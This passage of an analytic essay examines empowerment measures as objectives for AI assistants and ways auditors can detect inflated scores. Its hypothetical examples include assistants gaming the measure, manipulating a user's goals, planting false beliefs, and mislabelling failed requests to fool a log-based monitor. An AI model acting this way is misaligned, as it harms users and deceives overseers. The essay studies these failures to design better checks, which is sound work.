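Coverage also ensures that the capabilities are not all zero at once. If they could be, the proof would not yield a usable formula. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop coverage because their theorem about what an observer learns requires that no goal is already satisfied before the person acts. Without coverage, a person's power can be minus infinity.

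### The toggle board again

The toggle board is a simple test of the repair. With the four rooms as the goals, every capability is 0 under the useless switch interface and 1 under the useful room interface. Individual power is therefore minus infinity for the switch interface and 2 bits for the room interface. Empowerment was higher for the switch interface, at 9 bits compared with 3.70 bits for the room interface.

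We calculated the results for other lists of goals, using γ = 1 and a perfectly rational person. The example still has seven switches and three steps.

| Goals on the list | Switch interface | Room interface |
|---|---|---|
| The four rooms | −∞ | 2 bits |
| The four rooms and being in the hub | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Every state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |

The second list satisfies coverage because the person is always in the hub or a room. Under this list, the switch interface scores one goal, which the person has reached before doing anything.

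The third list has a separate goal for every combination of location and switch settings. On this list, individual power counts the 64 switch patterns or five locations that the person can reach, just as empowerment counts final states, so counting goals instead of states makes no difference. Discounting doesn't help much either. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the switch patterns score 5.29 bits and the locations score 2.08 bits.

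In 2025, Heitzig and Potham argued against making each state a goal. They thought such goals "implausibly specific" in complex environments and noted that a list of them would cause problems when someone refined the model of the world. Yet their 2026 proposal to prevent manipulation of the list makes every state a goal. Both concerns are reasonable, but we see no way to address both. People who write the list must rely on their own judgement, but generating it from the states would include every setting of every gadget in the model.

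In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a person in a small grid world could not open a locked door, and the list of possible goals contained every open cell. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach. This is desirable behaviour, but the robot had no gadgets to offer, so the experiment did not test whether it would prefer offering them to opening the door.

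### Gadgets that count in full

The additivity axiom shows exactly how a gadget enters the score. It applies when two parts of a person's life don't affect each other and each goal combines a goal for one part with a goal for the other, such as "in room 2 with the lamp on". The capabilities then multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log₂ [Σ C₁^ζ × Σ C₂^ζ] = I₁ + I₂

A lamp that the occupant can switch without error adds 1 bit if the goals specify whether it is on or off, and nothing if no goal involves the lamp. Suppose there is one goal for every combination of which of four rooms the occupant is in and whether each of three lamps is on or off. A house with one open room and three working switches scores 0 + 3 = 3 bits, while a house with all four rooms open and the lamps stuck in one position scores only 2.

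If no room is open, the person can't reach any combination, and the score is minus infinity however many lamps there are. Requiring coverage removes this protection, because the list must then include goals that the person can satisfy while staying in the hub. With those goals, m working lamps score m bits even if every door is locked.

Trivial control can even raise individual power more than it raises capacity. A lamp that flickers at random adds nothing to capacity, but with ζ = 2 it adds log₂ (2 × ¼) = −1 bit to individual power if its settings count as goals. Heitzig and Potham chose 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetric, so that complete control over k outcomes scores log₂ k and a purely random draw among them scores −log₂ k. Giving the flickering lamp a working switch therefore adds 2 bits, as much as opening all four rooms to someone who could enter only one.

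### How many options a fallible person can use

So far the person has made no mistakes. Heitzig and Potham also model a person who is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that better options are more likely to be chosen but errors remain possible. If one of k options on a menu leads to the person's goal, the chance that they pick it is

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how well the person chooses. If each option satisfies a different goal, individual power is

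I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

The first term rises as the menu grows, because there are more goals to reach. The second falls, because the person picks the wrong option more often. The two effects balance at

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. The table shows our calculations for these values and the capacity of the same menus.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Channel capacity |
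|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 91 | 18% | 1.60 bits | 6.51 bits |
| 364 | 5% | 0.00 bits | 8.51 bits |

A menu of 364 options gives this person no more power than a menu of one, so an assistant that maximizes individual power would stop adding options long before it reached 364.

The brake limits how many options the assistant offers, but not which ones. Suppose the occupant has four useful services, and the assistant adds 15 lamp patterns that also count as goals. Individual power rises from 1.60 to 2.40 bits, but the chance that someone who wants a doctor gets one falls from 87 to 53 percent.

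The preferred menu also grows quickly with the person's competence, β, from about 147 options when β is 5 to about 22,000 when β is 10. In the 2025 paper, β can depend on the person's situation, which gives the robot a reason to create conditions in which people choose well. This is a good incentive, but a person who chooses better can also use a larger number of trivial options.

Separate controls avoid the limit. At β = 3, a person using a two-way switch picks the right setting 95 percent of the time, so each independent lamp adds log₂ (2 × 0.95²), or about 0.86 bits. Twenty lamps add about 17 bits. This assumes that using one switch doesn't cause mistakes with the others. If the person has to divide their attention among the switches, the limit applies again.

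### Weighting goals by what people want

Neutrality can only be as good as the list, so an obvious remedy is to give some goals more weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a way of reading the formula that makes this easier to see. For a list of N goals,

I = log₂ N + log₂ (average of C^ζ)

The first term is larger for longer lists of goals, so adding lamp patterns that the person can reach raises the score. The second term measures how well the person would do if every goal were equally likely.

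Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the sum with an expected value under a prior, a set of probabilities for the person's possible goals. The assistant would start out ignorant and update the prior as it learned about the person. The probabilities add up to 1, so the log₂ N term disappears and the score cannot exceed zero.

Suppose the prior gives the four rooms a total weight of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the 64 board patterns. The switch interface then scores log₂ 0.01 ≈ −6.64 bits and the room interface about −0.01 bits. Adding switches can't reverse this ranking, because all the patterns together have a weight of only 0.01.

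The prior over goals must also allow for people not caring about the lamp. If every goal requires the lamp to be either on or off, and both are equally likely, a working switch still adds one bit. If 99 percent of the weight is on goals that don't involve the lamp, and the person can otherwise get what they want, the switch adds about 0.007 bits.

Counting attainable goals is the most direct remedy for trivial channels, but it gives up neutrality and protects unusual goals less. If one person in a thousand needs a dialysis clinic, and the prior reflects that share, closing the clinic lowers the measured empowerment of someone who can attain every goal on the list by only about 0.0014 bits. Learning the prior from how often people pursue their goals would give far more weight to switching on a lamp, which people do every day, than to calling an ambulance, which they may do once in their lives.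 Taylor's comparison of traffic lights and religious worship made the same point about counting restrictions.

A prior that adapts to one person can also go wrong. Someone who has learned that the front door never opens will stop trying it, and the assistant may infer that they don't want to leave. Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how quickly the assistant learns and forgets goals. The slowest setting gives a purely empowering agent, and faster learning makes it more like an ordinary assistant that helps with the goals it infers. Such an assistant can infer the wrong goal and block the true one, as happened in Du and colleagues' grid.

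Language models are another source of goals. Heitzig and Potham think their simple definition of a goal will make it easier to derive the list from the models' learned representations of world states and human goals. The models learn from many people's writing, so the assistant would need no data about the individual, and nobody could narrow the list by limiting what that person is used to.

Such a list would probably leave out most lamp patterns, since people rarely write about wanting them. It would also favour goals that people describe often and in many ways. Ten descriptions of a new car could count as ten goals, while a goal common in a community that publishes little might be missing. The measure would be neutral among the goals on the list, but which goals were listed would depend on the training data. Heitzig and Potham have not tested this approach, and their experiment used a list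 of grid cells.

### Counting only what affects survival

A third approach needs no list of wants. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) criticize definitions of meaning that depend on a goal assigned from outside, because the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing.

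Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a system, an environment, a starting distribution and a length of time.
2. Measure the system's viability at the end of that time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which is high when the system stays within a narrow range of states.
3. Scramble some of the information that connects the system with its environment, and measure viability again.
4. Find the smallest amount of information that preserves the original viability. Those bits are meaningful, and the rest are meaningless.

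Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any sooner, so the information a rock's state carries about its field has almost no value for its survival. A bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if someone moves it to a different forest, because it no longer knows where the food is. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a simulation in which adding noise to a forager's senses didn't affect its survival until the noise passed a threshold, after which survival fell steadily.

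One would apply the idea to empowerment by scrambling the link between a person's actions and their effects. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) shows that channel capacity can serve as the underlying measure, although it is about medicines. The occupant would live just as long if the lamp switches stopped working, so the lamps would count for nothing. The alarm that calls an ambulance would count, and so would the front door if the occupant needed it to get food.

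The measure distinguishes the lamp from the alarm without information about what people want, but it does so by counting survival as the only goal. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, objects that meaning often has little to do with survival. Bartlett imagines that the Buddha's early inspirations had been scrambled, and that he had remained an ordinary prince and lived just as long. The world would be very different, but the scrambled information would not count as semantic. By the same reasoning, control over one's religion, friendships or vote could score zero.

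Bartlett's alternative measures how much the distribution of possible futures changes when someone scrambles a piece of information, divided by the number of bits scrambled. This measure counts the Buddha's teachings, but it also counts control of the lamp again. Suppose the occupant always presses "on", and scrambling the command makes "on" and "off" equally likely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Bartlett suggests for measuring the change, is then about 0.31 bits. It would be the same if the button called an ambulance, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the futures, not what happens in them.

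Maximizing this measure of survival would also be dangerous. An assistant could lock the food cupboard with a code that changes daily and has 64 possible values. The occupant would then need 6 more bits of information to stay alive, so the score would rise. Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed their measure to describe systems and never suggested that an assistant should increase it. They acknowledge that the result depends on the timescale and on where the researcher draws the system's boundary. They say a suitable timescale for humans could be anywhere from a tenth of a second to a hundred years.

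### Whether there is a robust definition to find

All these repairs rest on the assumption that a better formula would capture what people mean by empowerment. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes doubts that such a formula exists, at least in a form useful for aligning AI. He is looking for what alignment researchers call a "True Name", a precise definition that holds up even when a powerful system optimizes for it.

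Counting attainable goals is difficult because people's goals are partly undecided and other people can change them. An adviser who tells someone a true fact may change what they want, and so may a manipulator. Byrnes could not find a principled way to distinguish these two kinds of influence. Penalizing an AI for any change in a person's goals would discourage it from giving useful information. One could instead ask what the person would want after unlimited reflection, but that question may not have a definite answer.

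Byrnes traces the problem to intuitions about free will. People think of someone as empowered when that person can fulfill their will, which people picture as having no cause. But the more accurately an AI can predict how a person's desires respond to circumstances, the less useful that picture is to it. Individual power relies on a similar assumption. It measures how well a person would do with each goal, and treats the goal as an input that nothing in the world determines.

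One advantage of a neutral score is that an assistant cannot raise it by changing what the person wants, because the formula doesn't include actual wants. A score weighted by a learned prior lacks this protection. Suppose the occupant is equally likely to want a doctor or a change of lighting, and can get only the lighting. The weighted score is log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. If the assistant persuades the occupant that only the lighting matters, the score rises to zero.

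Even with a neutral list, the assistant can have reasons to manipulate people. Heitzig and Potham say their robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped those people reach more goals, for example by getting them to cooperate when accurate beliefs would lead them not to.

Several readers thought Byrnes had given up too much. One argued that control theory gives the idea of wanting something a sound core, because a system can steer towards a target without any uncaused will. Another argued that human judgement could draw the line well enough if an AI reported borderline cases honestly. Byrnes replied to the first that a precise concept can overlap with an intuitive one without matching it fully. Individual power is a precise concept of this kind. Heitzig and Potham say they do not try to capture every aspect of power, only those a robot can reliably infer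 from its model of the world. A partial measure can still be useful, but it is a poor target for a system that will search hard for whatever the measure leaves out.

### The case for stopping short of the maximum

Heitzig and Potham draw a similar conclusion, which is why their robot maximizes the measure only softly. They describe the choice of βᵣ, which sets how strongly the robot favours higher scores, as a trade-off between two risks. If βᵣ is too low, the robot will too often take disempowering actions even when the measure scores them correctly, and if it is too high, the robot will reliably choose actions that only seem empowering because the measure or the world model is wrong. In 2025 they gave another reason for maximizing softly, which is that some randomness lets the robot explore and improve its model.

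The toggle board illustrates both risks. Suppose the robot serves one person, considers only the scores in our earlier table, and chooses each interface with probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ × score).

| Goals on the list | Chance of the useless interface, βᵣ = 1 | Chance of the useless interface, βᵣ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The four rooms and being in the hub | 17% | 0.03% |
| Every state | 93% | over 99.999% |

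Even with a good list of goals, soft maximization makes the robot lock the doors one time in six, when it could almost always have opened them. Soft maximization also cannot make up for a list full of switch patterns, with which the robot opens the doors only 7 percent of the time.

Heitzig and Potham also mention using human power as a constraint. The robot would help its user as usual, but could take an action only if it expected long-term human power not to fall below its present level. Such a robot would have no reason to fill a house with lamps to raise the score. But it could still cancel the stairlift contract if it installed enough lamps to keep the total from falling.

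## How inflated empowerment could be detected

When an AI replaces a stairlift with lamps the occupant can control, the total empowerment score doesn't fall, so the score alone can't reveal the loss. The easiest way to detect it is to compare the score with the opinion of the occupant, who will presumably report no longer being able to get upstairs.

### Whether people notice a loss of control

People notice when the controls they need stop working well. Trendafilov (2017), in *An information-theoretic account of human–computer interaction*, had twelve people steer a car along a winding road on a mobile phone. At each step they could move the car left, move it right or leave it alone, so empowerment was at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Trendafilov lowered empowerment by making the car jitter at random and by delaying its response. Each person played all three versions for two minutes apiece.

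| Version | Empowerment | Liked it best | Liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or delay | 1.58 bits | 9 people | 1 person |
| Noise | 0.49 bits | 3 people | 4 people |
| Noise and delay | 0.06 bits | Nobody | 7 people |

Lower empowerment went with more time off the road (a correlation of −0.47) and more frustration (−0.33). The frustration result is fragile because chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in twenty, and that figure treats the 36 ratings as independent even though 12 people gave three each. The players also steered about as well with 0.06 bits of empowerment as with 0.49, and they judged their own steering to be about as good.

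The participants' behaviour was a poor guide to how much control they had. As the controls got worse, four people moved their fingers less, three moved them more, and five hardly changed. An assistant that tracked only how much its user moved could not have told the good version of the controls from the bad ones.

The noise and delay impaired the only controls that the game required. The experiment therefore suggests that losing an important control would annoy people, but it doesn't show whether gaining many trivial ones would make up for the loss.

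### Control that people enjoy for its own sake

Control over trivial things like lamps might make up for losing quite a lot of other control, because people seem to like having an effect on things. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which a researcher tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to move the mobile. In similar studies, babies turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or set off a pattern of lights. They kept doing this after they had mostly stopped looking at the result, and they smiled and cooed when the effect depended on them but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

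Yiu and colleagues ran two experiments of their own with older children and adults. In one, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that each turned a star into another star. The first always made the same size of star, the second made a size that matched the slot the star went into, and the third made a random size. Only the second machine offers any empowerment (1.58 bits). Asked which machine they would keep for work, 75 percent of adults and 49 percent of children chose that one. For play, the figures fell to 59 and 31 percent, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines.

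The other experiment is closer to the problem of trivial channels. It used two machines and a new group of 66 children and 60 adults. On one machine the slot determined the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other the reverse was true. By our calculation, both machines have the same channel capacity, 1.58 bits. But 73 percent of children and 80 percent of adults chose the size machine for making things bigger, and 71 percent of children and 88 percent of adults chose the brightness machine for making things brighter.

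People with a definite goal thus distinguished useful control from trivial control, a difference the measure doesn't capture. Someone who needs a doctor will probably notice that a panel of lamps doesn't help, but someone with no particular goal may not, and they could fail to notice that they have lost the alarm call until they need it.

People can also feel in control of things they don't affect. In a lottery that the psychologist Ellen Langer ran for a 1975 paper on the "illusion of control", some office workers picked their own ticket and others received one. The draw was random, so picking made no difference to the odds. Those who had picked wanted an average of $8.67 to sell their $1 ticket, while the others wanted $1.96.

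Small choices can have real value. In 1976, Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment in an American nursing home. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, and let them choose a houseplant to look after and an evening to watch a film. He told residents on another floor that the staff would take care of them, and nurses watered their plants. After three weeks, the first group seemed happier and more active. Eighteen months later, 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group.

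The mortality result is weaker than Rodin and Langer first reported, and they published a correction because they had overstated its statistical significance. By our calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. The study also compared only two floors, and the talk about responsibility may have mattered more than the plants. Still, a plant that someone wants to look after is not a trivial channel, even if it looks like one to a designer, so an auditor would also be making a mistake by removing every small pleasure from the score.

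### Privacy settings that make people less careful

Giving people a visible control sometimes leads them to take larger risks. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) tested this in three surveys of university students. The paper distinguishes control over releasing information from control over how others use it afterwards. The second matters more once the information is out, but privacy settings usually provide the first.

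In the first survey, 132 students answered questions for a campus networking site. The researchers told half of them that the site would publish every profile, and the rest that it would publish a random half of the profiles. Random selection gave students in the second group less control over publication. Although their profiles were less likely to appear, these students were more careful, answering 61.5 percent of the most intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent among students whose profiles were certain to appear.

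A second survey, of 200 students, also varied who could see the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff, and not only other students, could read the answers. When publication was certain, giving staff access made much less difference. Students reported more concern about privacy when a random half of the profiles would be published to students only than when all would be published to students and staff.

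The third survey asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about matters such as stealing and drug use. In one version, the researchers would publish any answer a student gave. In another, they would publish an answer only if the student ticked a box for that question. Students with these boxes worried less and agreed to publish more. In two further versions, a single box covered all the answers, and every student ticked it. One of these versions also asked permission to publish the student's sex, age and country of birth, and every student agreed, although these details make people much easier to identify.

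Without the ten boxes, each question has three possible results: a published yes, a published no, or no answer. Over ten questions, that gives an empowerment score of 10·log₂ 3, or 15.8 bits. With the boxes, a student can also give the researchers a yes or a no that stays unpublished. If the tracked variables include what the researchers learn, the score rises to 10·log₂ 5, or 23.2 bits. The extra 7.4 bits give students no more control over what the public can see, since they could already keep an answer out of print by not giving it.

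Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard shows that anyone revealed too much. Some students may have been glad to share. But their behaviour responded to the form of the control and hardly at all to the danger of identification, which is evidence of a mistake. If someone had asked these students how they felt about their privacy, those taking the greatest risk would have given the most reassuring answers.

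### YouTube's feedback buttons

According to YouTube's help pages, users can influence their recommendations, for instance by removing videos from their watch history (Fortune, 2022). The non-profit Mozilla tested that claim with data from 22,722 volunteers and published the results in 2022 as *Does This Button Work?* The volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on videos. According to the article *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, the button looked the same to everyone but sent YouTube different signals for different people, and no signal for a control group.

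Mozilla's results appear below, with our estimate of each signal's channel capacity for a single recommendation. The estimate assumes that the unwanted video would certainly have appeared if the user had done nothing.

| Signal | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 0.27 bits |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 0.17 bits |
| Dislike | 12% | 0.07 bits |
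| Not interested | 11% | 0.06 bits |

These YouTube buttons would have scored low on empowerment if the modeller had tracked recommendations. If the modeller had tracked only the immediate change on the page, a button that reliably changed colour when clicked would have scored a full bit, whatever its effect on recommendations.

Of the 2,757 people Mozilla surveyed, 39.3 percent felt that YouTube's controls made no difference, according to a summary on Slashdot. Engadget reported that some watched while logged out or used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to avoid unwanted suggestions. The Washington Examiner quoted one user who told Mozilla that "nothing changed". But about 60 percent of respondents did not say that the controls were useless, even though they had volunteered for a project called RegretsReporter and were probably less content than most users. YouTube rejected the findings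 and said that the method ignored how its controls work.

None of the studies above involved an assistant that maximizes empowerment, so they can only suggest how well user satisfaction would work as a check on one. Satisfaction seems most reliable when people are trying to do something specific and can see for themselves whether it worked, as with the car on the phone. Judging this was harder for the YouTube users, because they couldn't know what the site would have recommended without the click. It was hardest for the students, because any misuse of their answers would happen later, where they couldn't see it. An assistant that replaced control over distant or rare events with something pleasant and immediate could get good ratings for a long time.

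### Two statistics from the logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check, called the satisfaction floor, that does not depend on how people feel. It is a lower bound on goal revelation, the number of bits of information that events provide about which goal a person was pursuing. An auditor can estimate the floor from the logs of a system in use.

The auditor divides the log into windows, in each of which the person pursues one goal from a list of N. Two averages are then enough:

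- Efficacy, P, is the share of windows in which the person attains the goal they were pursuing.
- Specificity, K, is the average number of goals on the list that the events in a window satisfy, whether or not the person was pursuing them. Despite the name, a lower K means more specific outcomes.

If someone drew a goal from the list at random, the events in a window would satisfy it with probability K/N. The floor measures how far the success rate under pursuit differs from this chance rate:

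floor = P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

Goal revelation measures how different the real log is from one in which the goals have been shuffled among the windows, so that goals and events are unrelated. The formula gives the difference that remains when both logs record only whether each window satisfied the goal attached to it, which happens with probability P in the real log and K/N in the shuffled one. Discarding information cannot make the logs more different, so the formula gives a lower bound on goal revelation.

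Suppose there are four goals, people attain the one they pursue in 90 percent of windows, and each window satisfies one goal on average. The chance rate is then 0.25, and the floor is

0.9 × log₂ (0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/0.75) = 1.66 − 0.29 = 1.37 bits

If an interface never satisfies any goal, P and K are both zero, and so is the floor. The toggle board is such an interface, so an audit would list its 9 bits of empowerment next to a floor of 0.

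The floor can mislead anyone who reads it without the two averages behind it. These are our calculations for other interfaces with four goals:

| What the interface does | Efficacy | Specificity | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always satisfies the pursued goal and no other | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Satisfies one goal at random | 0.25 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Satisfies all four goals in every window | 1 | 4 | 0 bits |
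| Always satisfies exactly one goal, never the pursued one | 0 | 1 | 0.42 bits |

An assistant that gives people everything on the list scores zero because its behavior gives no information about which item they wanted, but one that reliably delivers the wrong item scores above zero because its failures do give some information. Swapping the interface's two results raises the lower bound from 0.65 to 0.86 bits, even though people's success rate falls from 90 percent to zero.

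Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that P − K/N is positive when pursuit does better than chance and negative when it does worse. An auditor should therefore check the sign first, and treat the floor as evidence of working control only if the sign is positive.

### What the logs have to record

To calculate the averages, the auditor needs to know which goals each window satisfied and which one the person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the estimate is only as good as these labels. If the assistant writes them, it can raise the floor by marking failed requests as completed. For example, if there are four goals and half of all windows satisfy the wrong one, the true floor is 0.21 bits. If the assistant mislabels enough of those windows as successes to raise the recorded efficacy to 0.9, the calculated floor is 1.37 bits.

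If an auditor infers people's goals from the outcomes they get, measured efficacy will be perfect however badly the system works. For example, someone who asks for a doctor and gets a taxi would be recorded as having wanted a taxi. The auditor has to learn the goal some other way, such as by asking the person beforehand.

How often people pursue each goal matters too. The theorem assumes that all goals on the list are equally likely, but a real log will contain far more windows about lighting than about medical care. If 98 of 100 windows concern lamps that always work and two concern a doctor who never comes, the raw success rate is 98 percent. Averaging the success rates of the two goals gives 50 percent. Even this average misses an occupant who has stopped trying to reach the doctor, because the windows only record goals that people still pursue.

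The choice of goals on the list can undermine the check as easily as it undermines individual power. If the list consisted of the toggle board's 64 switch patterns, the board would have a floor of 6 bits. The length of the windows also excludes some goals. A log divided into days cannot show whether someone recovered from an illness over a year, and the theory doesn't cover goals with no end date, such as never losing one's home.

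Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the floor should be used as a monitor and not as a reward, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. False labels could cause this, but the formula also creates bad incentives when every label is correct. For example, an assistant might always deliver whichever of four things the occupant asks for, one of which is a warm house. If it delivers nothing else, the floor is 2 bits. If it also keeps the house warm all the time, the events in three out of four windows satisfy an extra goal, so specificity rises to 1.75 and the floor drops to 1.19 bits. An assistant rewarded for a higher floor would turn the heating off until someone asked for it.

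### Removing a channel

A simpler test targets the trivial channels themselves. Switch off one control channel, leave everything else alone, and see whether any goal becomes harder to reach. For each goal, the quantity to compare is

loss = capability with the channel − capability without it

If disabling a channel causes no loss for any goal on the list, the channel adds bits of empowerment without helping the person reach those goals. If only the toggle board's switches were working, disabling them would lower empowerment from 9 bits to 0, but the capability for every room would stay at 0. Locking the doors when only they were working would lower empowerment by just 3.70 bits, but the capability for every room would fall from 1 to 0.

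The test can mislead in a house where one device can stand in for another. If the occupant has two telephones, removing either one makes no difference, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that both were trivial. Testing every combination of 20 devices would take over a million trials. It is quicker to remove all the seemingly trivial devices together. If no goal becomes harder, none of them was needed. If a goal does become harder, the auditor can put devices back until the difficulty disappears.

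Some removals will make a goal easier to reach. For instance, someone who makes mistakes with long menus is more likely to get a doctor on request once the lamp patterns are gone. The loss is then negative, which means the gadgets were doing harm that neither the empowerment score nor a simple count of useful options would reveal.

Rare needs are the main practical difficulty. If a household calls an ambulance once in five years, a month-long trial has about one chance in sixty of including a call, and disconnecting the alarm to test the household's response would be unsafe. The auditor has to use a drill or a simulation instead, and a simulation is only as reliable as its model of the house. Using the assistant's own model would be unwise, because the assistant may have learned to omit features such as the door.

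For less dangerous controls, a version of the test based on Mozilla's control group can also measure users' satisfaction. The auditor leaves the button in place and, with the users' consent, disconnects it for a random half of them. If the two halves are equally satisfied but the disconnected half attains fewer goals, the button matters and users' satisfaction doesn't reflect that. If both halves attain their goals equally often and only their satisfaction differs, the button may still be worth keeping, but the auditor should ask users what they wanted from it, because the list of goals probably omits it.
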